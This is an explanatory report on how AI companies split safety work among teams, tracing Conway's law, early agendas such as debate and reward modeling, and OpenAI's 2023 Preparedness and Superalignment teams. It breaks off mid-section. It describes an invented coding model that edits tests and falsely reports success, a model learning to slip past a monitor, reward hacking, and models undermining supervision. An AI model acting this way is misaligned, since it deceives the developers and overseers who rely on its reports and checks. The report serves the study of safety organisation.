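# How AI Companies Divide Safety Work, and What Their Team Structures Assume About Alignment

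## What a team structure says about alignment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI systems, and each divides its safety researchers and engineers among teams. These teams have had names such as interpretability, alignment science, safeguards, preparedness and superalignment. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers, users or society intend. Nobody has solved alignment, and researchers disagree about what its parts are, so a company that divides the work among teams has to assume some answer.

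The terms misuse and misalignment recur in every company's division of safety work. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as a criminal who gets a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. Misalignment is harm that comes from the system's own unintended aims or behavior, whatever the user wanted. The two can be hard to separate. If a thief hides instructions in a web page and an AI assistant obeys them while shopping for its owner, the harm involves both a bad actor and a system that followed the wrong person.

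Developers make a language model in two broad stages. They first train it on a large amount of text, which gives it general abilities, and then use post-training to turn it into a usable assistant or agent. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat behavior that earns a high score, called the reward. An evaluation tests the resulting model. A dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, tests whether the model could do serious harm in areas such as biology or cyberattacks if it or its user tried. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting who has access.

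### What a structure fixes

When a company divides alignment among separate teams, it adopts a way of breaking down the problem, even if no one wrote it down. The team structure then determines three things.

A company's team structure determines which safety problems its staff are assigned to work on. If a company has a team for biological misuse but none for AI systems that deceive their overseers, some of its staff look for biological misuse every working day, while deception gets attention only when someone goes outside their assigned work.

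A team structure determines who owns each problem, where the owner is the team that must act on the problem and answer for it if it goes wrong. Five teams may worry about deception, write about it and cite each other's memos, and still leave an ownership gap, meaning that none of them is responsible for solving it.

A team structure also determines how many staff and how much computing power each team has, and what say it has over whether a model launches. Organization charts usually leave out these powers, so teams at two companies can have the same name and brief even though one can stop a release and the other can only send its findings to the people who decide.

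### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organizations design systems that copy their own communication structures. Programmers came to call this Conway's law.

Conway's argument represents a system as a diagram, with a point for each part and a line between any two parts that have to work together. Where a line joins two parts, the groups that designed them must have agreed on how the parts connect. Groups whose parts don't connect had nothing to negotiate. The diagram therefore also shows which groups negotiated with each other, once all the parts designed by one group are merged into a single point. Conway himself put the word "proof" in quotation marks, and granted in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. He later recounted that the *Harvard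 Business Review* had rejected the paper on the grounds that he had not proved his thesis.

His examples are closer to anecdotes. One research organization had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

The part of Conway's argument most relevant to safety teams concerns the time before any design exists. Managers can't assign tasks until they have a rough idea of the parts, so the first division of labor already contains a guess about the design. Each delegation then narrows the designs anyone can pursue, because some alternatives would require communication between people who have no channel for it. Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased." Since the first design is almost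 never the best one, he wanted organizations to be lean and flexible enough to change their structure.

Management researchers later turned the idea into a testable claim called the mirroring hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, ties between people, such as regular communication, a shared site or a common employer, match the technical dependencies in their work. A dependency exists where a change in one part may force a change in another. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, illustrate this with three workers. Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's task depends on nobody's. If the hypothesis holds, Alice and Bob will have a tie and Carol will have none. The hypothesis doesn't specify the direction of cause. Managers may group people to suit the technology, or existing groups may shape the technology.

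Colfer and Baldwin gathered 142 studies, most commonly of software, cars and semiconductors. Of these, 68 examined whether the pattern occurs. The table gives the count for these 68, including two subgroups of the firm studies that are relevant to research work.

| Studies of whether mirroring occurs | Fitted | Partly fitted | Did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firm and industry studies (50) | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
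| – work within a single firm (16) | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| – management of knowledge (6) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects (18) | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

The failures are concentrated in open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software, where volunteers work on freely available code. In several projects, short-lived groups worked closely together and then dispersed, or a core group of developers contributed throughout the code. People could also coordinate without talking, by looking at the current state of the program, changing it and seeing what happened.

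In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) ran a more direct test by comparing programs that do the same job. They matched open-source programs, written by scattered contributors, with programs written by small, close-knit teams, mostly in companies. For each program they calculated the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. In personal finance software, the figure was 7.7% for the open-source program and 47.1% for its counterpart. The figure was higher for the close-knit team's program in all five product types, by a factor of between two and six.

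The closest thing to an exception was Gnumeric, an open-source spreadsheet with a figure of 23.6%, far above the other open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to it, so its organization was not very scattered. This explanation came after the fact, but it does fit. The result is also more compatible with the failures in the table than it first appears, because loose organizations can produce loosely connected programs overall even when nobody can match particular contributors to particular parts.

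The evidence on whether mirroring helps is more mixed. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 64 studies of firm performance, some of which fall into more than one category. Mirrored organizations did well in 21 and badly in 6, while unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in 10. All of those 10 bad outcomes came from what Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization, in which a firm splits work into separate modules before it knows how the parts affect each other. Ford, for example, moved quickly to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to suppliers and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

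Five of the six mirrored organizations that did badly had the opposite problem. Their structure fit the current technology so closely that they could not respond when its parts were arranged in a new way. Established makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, struggled even to see the advantages of the new arrangements.

Partial mirroring, in which each group keeps to its own tasks but knows a good deal about its neighbors' work, had the most consistent record, doing well in all 20 studies where it appeared. Colfer and Baldwin distrust that result because management scholars like to study successful firms, and nobody seems to have looked for firms that tried partial mirroring and failed.

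### What carries over to research teams

The review's percentages can't be applied directly to AI companies, because its breakdown by industry has no entry for AI research. The 70% figure for firm studies doesn't give the probability that a given laboratory's teams match the structure of its problem. The six studies on knowledge management are the closest comparison, and most of them fit the pattern only partly.

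A language model also lacks the separable parts that the theory needs, unlike a car, whose windshield wipers can be left to one supplier. Honesty, refusals and coding skill all depend on the same numerical weights, so post-training aimed at one can change the others. If the organization's structure is reflected anywhere, it is more likely to be in the test suites, monitors, usage policies and research papers around the model.

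The company's account of what alignment consists of may take that shape too. Conway's definition of a system included theories. His example was the explanation produced by an air-crash investigation, which has subtheories about the flight path, the radio traffic and the damage. A company with an interpretability team, a monitoring team and an evaluation team might well come to describe alignment as a problem with those three parts. This is an extrapolation, and none of the evidence above tests it.

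Another reason to be cautious in reading organization charts is that Conway's claim was about who communicates with whom, and an official hierarchy shows this only to the extent that people follow it. Researchers who share a code base and message channels may work more like contributors to an open-source project than employees of a car company. Colfer and Baldwin expected firms to adopt these looser methods as digital tools spread.

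*Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019) used a 1990s survey of large American companies that recorded how much of each research budget came from headquarters and how much from business units. When headquarters funded a larger share, more of the firm's inventors became connected through joint patents, and the patents drew on and influenced a wider range of technology. Changes in who worked with whom accounted for only about 13% to 18% of the link between budgets and patents. Moving budgets back to the business units was followed by little change in either collaboration or patents. The study could not establish cause, and patents are a rough stand-in for alignment research. Still, the difference between the two directions is a reason to doubt that every reorganization changes the work, or that reversing one undoes its effects.

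The warning about premature modularization probably carries over best to alignment work. Colfer and Baldwin tie it to complex, fast-changing systems where the people in charge do not yet know all the dependencies, which is a fair description of alignment.

### One failure, four owners

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to repair a program. The program comes with automated tests, small checks that compare its output with the right answer, and three of them fail. The model does not find the bug. It opens the test file, changes the expected answers to match the faulty output, and reports that all tests now pass. They do, and the program is as broken as before. (The case is invented, though real incidents raise the same difficulty.)

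No user intended harm in this case, so a team responsible for misuse has no reason to take it on. The facts do not otherwise determine which team should handle it.

The post-training team would see test editing as a training failure. If the reward in its coding exercises depends on whether the tests pass, a model that edits the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug, and training strengthens both habits. The team can change what gets rewarded by locking the test files and scoring the model on tests it never sees, then train again. This takes computing power, but it is the only available remedy that targets what the model tends to do.

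Suppose a coding model edits a test file when the user asked only for a repair. A monitoring team, which watches what models do in use, would see this as a failure to detect the edit. It might add a second model that flags any such edits. The coding model would keep trying to make them, but the company would catch them more often.

The product team treats the same event as a defect because a customer received broken code and a false report. Engineers could make test files read-only by default or require the user's permission before the tool edits them. But they have to weigh this defect against others, and if they rank defects by complaints, they will rank this one too low, because customers who never open the test file won't know that anything is wrong.

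The evaluation team worries that the model may also have altered tests during a coding evaluation, in which case its score would overstate how well it repairs programs. The evaluators can move the tests out of the model's reach, rerun the evaluation and correct the score, but this doesn't change the model.

A company could, and perhaps should, use all of these remedies, but they affect each other. Say the post-training team penalizes the model in training whenever the monitoring team's alarm goes off. The model may stop altering tests, or it may learn to alter them in ways the alarm misses. In the second case, flagged incidents fall while the behavior continues, and the monitoring team reports an improvement. The two teams relate to each other as Bob does to Alice, so a structure that treats either of them as Carol has split the problem too early.

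A team's powers matter here as much as its label. An evaluation team can hold the model back until someone retrains it if it has the power to block a launch, but otherwise it can only report the finding. The model's underlying readiness to fake success when honest work is hard could also appear well outside coding. Each team may fix its own part of the problem and assume that another team is handling this tendency. In that case no team is responsible for it, which is hard to notice because all four tickets are closed.

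### The main positions

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI divided safety work by how advanced the AI was, with separate teams for models already in use, the next generation and a future superintelligence. Anthropic has leaned towards dividing it by research approach, so the people who explain a model's behavior from its internal workings are on a different team from those who, for example, try to break the company's own alignment methods. Google DeepMind has kept technical safety research separate from responsibility work, which covers how the company governs and releases its models. Others think safety work belongs inside model development, among the people whose training decisions shape the model's behavior. Sceptics doubt that any of these structures reflects much of a theory of alignment, and think they mostly result from people and politics, such as who joined, who left and who won the most recent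 dispute over computing power.

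## The first safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2016–2021

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, six months after OpenAI was founded, listed safety problems that later gave the first safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind much of their agenda. Of the six researchers who wrote it, only John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Three were at Google Brain, a separate laboratory from Google's DeepMind, and two were at universities. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, three of the six, later moved to OpenAI and led safety research there.

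### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, and thought talk of superintelligence tended to become speculative and imprecise. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

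Sometimes the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its way, which is a *negative side effect*. Penalizing broken vases doesn't help much, because the robot could damage many other things in an office. Penalizing every change to the room also fails, because the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. The other result of a wrong objective is *reward hacking*. A robot rewarded when it sees no mess can switch off its camera, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

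In other cases the designer knows what the robot should do but can't check its work often enough. For example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would reveal its mistakes, but nobody can ask them about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this problem *scalable oversight*.

Even with a correct objective, the robot can do harm while it is learning, or because it learned in a different setting from the one where it works. *Safe exploration* means trying new ways to mop without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in. A robot that learned on factory floors may use harsh cleaning materials in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap, with high confidence that it is doing well.

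The paper also describes six other subjects as urgent but sets them aside: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Abuse is what this report calls misuse, and transparency covers what researchers now call interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. Later lists were broader. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the five problems and contrasts them with a survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that added monitoring and effects on wider social systems.

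### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI's early safety groups formed around particular researchers and the methods they believed in, instead of each taking one of the five problems on the 2016 list. Two of the groups worked on subjects the list had set aside.

Amodei's safety researchers began with scalable oversight. They and colleagues at DeepMind studied whether a person could teach a system a task by comparing examples of its behavior, without anyone writing a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had three authors from each company.

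Their method runs three processes at once. An agent, the program that is learning to act, attempts the task. A person watches pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains to score highly on its predictions. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

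$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. (The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.)

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned something on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human comparisons beat one trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In the best-known result, which had no score to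 compare with, the researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

The evidence was thin in places, since each result with real human feedback came from a single run, and one of the authors supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks. But the labor for 5,000 comparisons cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage. The method later became a standard part of post-training for chat assistants, and researchers are still changing it. *SP3O* (2026), for example, learns from comparisons of segments without a separate reward model.

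Comparisons only help if the person can tell which behavior is better. For harder questions, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to win a debate against each other in front of a human judge (*AI safety via debate*, 2018). They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a billion, along with the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then has to split that half and give two more counts. After about 30 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory, if both sides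 play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an impractically long time. Irving and colleagues offered the comparison with PSPACE as an analogy and did not expect real systems to get that far.

Their one formal experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each argued for a different digit by revealing pixels in turn.

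| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The 2018 paper's headline figures, in the last column, come from a judge choosing between only two digits, whereas the judge alone chose among ten. The middle column is the fairer comparison because any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. By that measure, debate helped by 15 points with six pixels and by about 12 with four. The experiment had no human judge, and a search program with full access to the judge, rather than trained debaters, chose the pixels. Irving and colleagues left proper human tests for later and worried that people might believe whichever side already agreed with them.

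Research on debate has continued. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) identified conditions under which the honest side can win with limited computing time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained language models to debate, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyzed the debate game with superintelligent debaters.

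Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, called Clarity. The team's paper *Zoom In* (2020) argued that researchers could understand image-recognition networks by studying their parts. Some parts respond to recognizable features, such as curves or wheels, and the connections between them form small circuits that build complicated features out of simple ones. The paper also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, which would let researchers reuse what they learn. Olah took this work to Anthropic, and OpenAI has continued its own interpretability research. For *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained models with simpler internal connections.

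Jack Clark managed OpenAI's policy team, which worked with technical teams on releases and dealt most directly with misuse of any group at the company. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the largest version, fearing people would use it to produce deceptive text, then released bigger versions in stages over the year. On the day of the announcement, Clark and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage discussed malicious uses of AI in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage stayed after Clark and Askell left, and Krohn (2022) introduced him as head of policy research in *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*.

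### DeepMind's three headings

DeepMind sorted its technical safety research under three headings in September 2018. The scheme came from Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and their colleagues on the safety team, and Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced it on a forum for alignment researchers. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna, a member of that team.)

*Specification* means giving a system a goal that captures what its designers want. *Robustness* means keeping it safe when conditions change or someone attacks it. *Assurance* means making sure people can monitor and control the system once it is running, which includes understanding what it is doing and switching it off.

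Most of the 2016 list fits under the first two headings. The vase and the disabled camera are specification failures, while the wet mop and the factory chemicals are robustness failures. Scalable oversight fits less neatly, since it concerns how people can supply a specification they can't practically spell out. Assurance added the transparency research that Amodei and colleagues had set aside, as well as the need to catch mistakes designers might make under the other two headings. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in an overview for policymakers, though Google DeepMind has since organized its published safety approach around risks such as misuse and misalignment.

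DeepMind's most developed plan for specification was reward modeling, which generalized the 2017 preferences method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divided the problem between a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and an agent, which learns through reinforcement learning how to achieve it.

They hoped this would solve every specification problem at once. If a reward model can learn that people dislike broken vases, disabled cameras and robots that resist being switched off, then researchers don't need a separate theory of each. One team working on reward models could then replace several teams working on particular failures.

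Leike and colleagues based the plan on the assumptions that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They compared such tasks to puzzles whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it, although asking for an explanation can help.

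When a task is too hard for a person to judge, the plan uses *recursive reward modeling*. Suppose a company wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the company first trains simpler assistants to summarize the plot, follow the characters and check the grammar. People can judge the assistants' work directly, then use their help to judge the novels. The resulting agent might in turn help people evaluate an even harder task. At each step, people delegate more of the evaluation to machines.

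Leike and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether small errors in the assistants would grow from one step to the next. They also noted that the assistants must cover every important aspect of the task. If no one checks the quality of the novel's dialogue, for example, training may change the dialogue in any way that raises the score elsewhere. A company that divides alignment among teams has the same difficulty with problems it assigns to no team. The basic method is now routine, and AI developers commonly use models to help grade other models, but the full recursive version is still more of a research aim than a finished technique.

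Leike and colleagues explicitly left out whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. DeepMind had a separate group for such questions, DeepMind Ethics & Society, which it launched in October 2017 under Verity Harding and Sean Legassick to study topics such as fairness, accountability and the economic effects of AI. One part of the company therefore worked on the technical question of how to make a system follow someone's intentions, while another worked on whose intentions it should follow. This division is harder to maintain for a chatbot with millions of users than for a robot that serves one person, because the people who write instructions for the chatbot's human raters are already choosing whose preferences count.

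### The departures from OpenAI

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving, lead author on the debate paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he argued for more work on large language models. By 2022, DeepMind had an Alignment team and a Scalable Alignment team within its technical safety group. The Alignment team studied how a system might come to knowingly act against its makers' wishes. Irving's Scalable Alignment team worked on getting systems to do what people want even when people have trouble working out what that is, continuing research he had begun at OpenAI.

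A much larger change came on December 29, 2020, when OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving (OpenAI, 2020). The company said he and several colleagues planned a project with less product development and more research. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* soon listed Clark, Olah, Askell, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann among the others who had left. The new project was Anthropic, which in 2021 described its aim as developing safety techniques together with large models (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

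OpenAI's statement about the departures was friendly, but other accounts describe a serious dispute with its executives. Several of the people who left had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it is hard to describe the split as one between safety staff and engineers. Amodei had wanted to try learning from human preferences on language, which required a model good enough to hold a conversation about values. His safety agenda was therefore one of the reasons for building larger models. Critics say that this group did more to speed up AI than to make it safe, and the charge is hard to dismiss because some of the same people worked on both safety and the larger models.

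OpenAI lost the leaders of both its interpretability and policy groups within weeks. Christiano also left in early 2021 and founded a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The agenda that still had a leader was learning from human feedback. A commenter in the same thread reported that Jan Leike had just joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team. Leike was the lead author of DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda, and in 2022 OpenAI published an alignment plan that followed it closely, with human feedback for tasks people can judge and AI assistance for those they can't. Leike had brought reward modeling to OpenAI, much as Irving had taken debate to DeepMind. At this stage, who worked where seems to explain the two companies' programs better than any settled difference in their theories of alignment.

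### What the two companies covered

The companies already agreed on a good deal before those moves. The table compares what each covered over the whole period, based on the groups and publications described above.

| Subproblem | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Learning goals from people | Safety researchers, from 2017 | Reward modeling |
| Supervising tasks people can't judge | Debate | Recursive reward modeling, later Scalable Alignment |
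| Robustness and safe exploration | Individual projects | One of three headings |
| Interpretability | The Clarity team | Part of assurance |
| Social and policy questions | Policy team, involved in releases | Separate Ethics & Society unit |
| Misuse by customers | Policy staff studied it | Ethics & Society studied it |
| Dangerous-capability testing | No team | No team |
| Security of models against theft | Outside the safety agenda | Outside the safety agenda |

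OpenAI and DeepMind differed most clearly on interpretability. DeepMind recognized the problem as part of assurance, but only OpenAI had a team with a prominent program devoted to it. Amodei later described Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic program for understanding the insides of these models. DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, treated monitoring and shutting down a running system as a main branch of safety research.

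How little the companies were selling helps explain the gaps in the last three rows. OpenAI released its first commercial product, which gave outside programmers access to GPT-3, in 2020. Before then, there were hardly any customers to misuse a model, and few models could have given serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some of OpenAI's policy staff specialized in attacking technical systems to find their weaknesses, but neither company appears to have had a team with standing responsibility for testing each new model.

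### The case for dividing by subproblem

A team that owns a technical subproblem can build expertise that outlasts any one product. Amodei and colleagues made a similar argument about side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a solution for one might transfer to the other. If each product team wrote its own rules about furniture, nobody would look for the general solution.

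Reward modeling also lets researchers check, when an agent misbehaves, whether the reward model learned the wrong goal or the agent failed to pursue the right one. These problems require different work. Engineers can replace the agent with a more capable one while keeping what people taught the reward model. If the two parts are separable, a company can sensibly assign them to different teams.

The 2017 experiments suggest that reward modeling and agent training are hard to separate. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true score, and collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned odd behavior that scored well on that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced extremely long rallies.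 Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. A reward team therefore can't finish its model before handing it to a training team.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, objected to treating safety as a separate specialty. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared AI safety to bridge design, where keeping the bridge standing is part of every engineer's job. The comparison counts against leaving safety to specialists alone, though it leaves room for employing them, as bridge builders do.

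Another objection is that the early lists described the wrong kind of AI system. Amodei and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement-learning agents and systems trained from labeled examples, and Leike and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that act in an environment and collect rewards. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but used pixels because dialogue systems were still far too weak. A few years later, the central systems were language models that acquired most of their knowledge from text before any training with rewards.

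Language models changed which safety problems needed people. A chatbot that only writes text can't break objects around it, and it can try out bad answers in training without hurting anyone, so side effects and safe exploration became less pressing. Developers instead had to deal with models that stated falsehoods fluently, obeyed malicious users or had abilities nobody had planned or tested for. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentioned a language model that confidently produces offensive text, but only as an example of distributional shift. A company with a permanent team for each of the paper's five problems would have had two teams with too little work and no team for misuse.

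The objection is weaker against the rest of the list. Reward hacking almost exactly describes a coding model that edits its tests, and scalable oversight became more important once models wrote programs too long for anyone to read. Side effects have also become relevant again, because language models now operate computers and can delete files while completing a task.

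## Dividing the work by how advanced the AI is: OpenAI, 2023–2024

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described one alignment plan with two time scales. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In the shorter term, OpenAI would use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and in the longer term, to help think of better alignment techniques. By December, the company had separate teams for current models, the next generation and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The reasoning was that these systems pose different problems, each needing people who work on it full time.

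### Three teams

In December 2023, OpenAI published a chart with its first Preparedness Framework that assigned current models to Safety Systems, frontier models to Preparedness and superintelligence to Superalignment (reproduced in The Decoder, *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*). A few days earlier, in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAl* (2023), Preparedness head Aleksander Madry had instead divided the work along a spectrum defined mostly by who does the harm.

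| | Safety Systems | Preparedness | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered, in OpenAI's chart | Current models | Frontier models | Superintelligence |
| Main worry, in Madry's talk | Bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems | What bad people can do with AI as it changes | Bad AIs harming people |
| Leaders | Lilian Weng | Aleksander Madry | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
| Main work | Guardrails and misuse monitoring | Dangerous-capability evaluations and forecasts | Research on supervising AI that people can't judge |

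OpenAI said its Safety Systems team focused on "mitigating misuse of current models and products like ChatGPT," as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. CoinGeek listed Weng as the team's head in May 2024.

The new structure also filled the vacancy left by Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, who stepped down in July 2023. The Information reported that OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with the three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). But his departure can't explain why OpenAI created Superalignment, because the company announced that team before he left.

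### What Preparedness was for

Before Preparedness existed, OpenAI relied heavily on outsiders to test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's (2023) update for the UK AI Safety Summit described how it had tested GPT-4. Outside cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them. Christiano's Alignment Research Center found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. Other testers found that GPT-4 sometimes saved hours of research into chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though access to the model alone was not enough to produce such a weapon.

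OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by Madry, in October 2023 to do this kind of testing continuously. The team would measure how dangerous each new model was, forecast how the danger would grow and help protect against it. It would also write and maintain a policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required protections. Such company policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, and OpenAI's became the Preparedness Framework.

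OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four categories of risk for the team to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. Each category had levels from low to critical. A model reached the medium level in cybersecurity if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time those tasks took. It reached critical if, among other things, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software project without human help.

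The evaluators were supposed to test the most dangerous version of a model that they knew how to make. They would train a copy for a particular misuse, leave out the safety mitigations and test what it could do. They would then repeat the evaluation with the mitigations in place. OpenAI planned to run these evaluations throughout training, including whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had more than doubled.

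OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. It therefore also asked Preparedness to look for "unknown unknowns," and ran a public contest for ideas about misuse. Roughly 70% of the entrants emphasized persuasion, so asking the public may mostly turn up familiar dangers. However, the ten winners' ideas also included interfering with patients' medication and disrupting flight paths.

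### Superalignment's plan

Superalignment started from the worry that people couldn't judge a superintelligent system's work well enough to train it with human feedback. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever proposed to get around this by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher."

1. **Train the researcher.** People would use other AI systems to help them evaluate work that is hard to judge, which is scalable oversight. The team would also study generalization, in this case how a model's behavior on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they can't.
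2. **Validate it.** Automated searches would look for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. The second kind of search requires automated interpretability, because a large model has far too many parts for people to inspect by hand.
3. **Stress-test the whole process.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. If the methods missed a model that was bad on purpose, nobody should trust them to clear a new one.
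4. **Hand over the problem.** OpenAI would use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the automated researcher's work, and so align more capable systems in steps until it reached superintelligence.

The first step resembles the recursive reward modeling that Leike had proposed at DeepMind. The fourth step changes who does the research. In the 2023 podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, AXRP's interviewer summarized the plan as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and "then using it to solve the rest of the problem."

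The plan looks circular, since OpenAI would need an aligned AI system to work out how to align AI systems. Its defenders can answer that people would only have to align the first system directly, not a superintelligence, and that this system only has to be about as capable as a person, so people would still have a reasonable chance of checking its work. This depends on alignment research being easier to check than to do, and it might not be. Experts can miss a flaw in a proof, and a proposed method might work on every available model and fail on the first one capable enough to evade it. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged part of the difficulty in a footnote, warning that future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

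They gave themselves four years, until July 2027. They used "solve" to mean producing evidence and arguments that would convince both machine-learning researchers and the safety community. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed.

In the announcement, OpenAI also made the best-known promise in the history of these teams, to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is computing power, in practice mostly the use of specialized chips. The words "to date" limit the pledge to what the company had secured by the summer of 2023. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and 800 units three years later, the pledge would still be 20 units, or 2.5% of the later total.

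The wording also did not specify who would receive the compute. OpenAI pledged it to the problem rather than explicitly to the team, which it called its "chief basic research bet," and expected many other teams to contribute. The company did not say how much compute it would provide each year, so outsiders could not judge after one year whether it was on schedule. Sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the allocation.

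### Weak-to-strong generalization

Superalignment's first major paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested a small part of the plan. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

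They first trained the small model on the correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, and measured its accuracy. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

If the large model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the small one. If it worked out what the supervisor was getting at, it might do much better, because it already had most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training and only needed to learn which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured this with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

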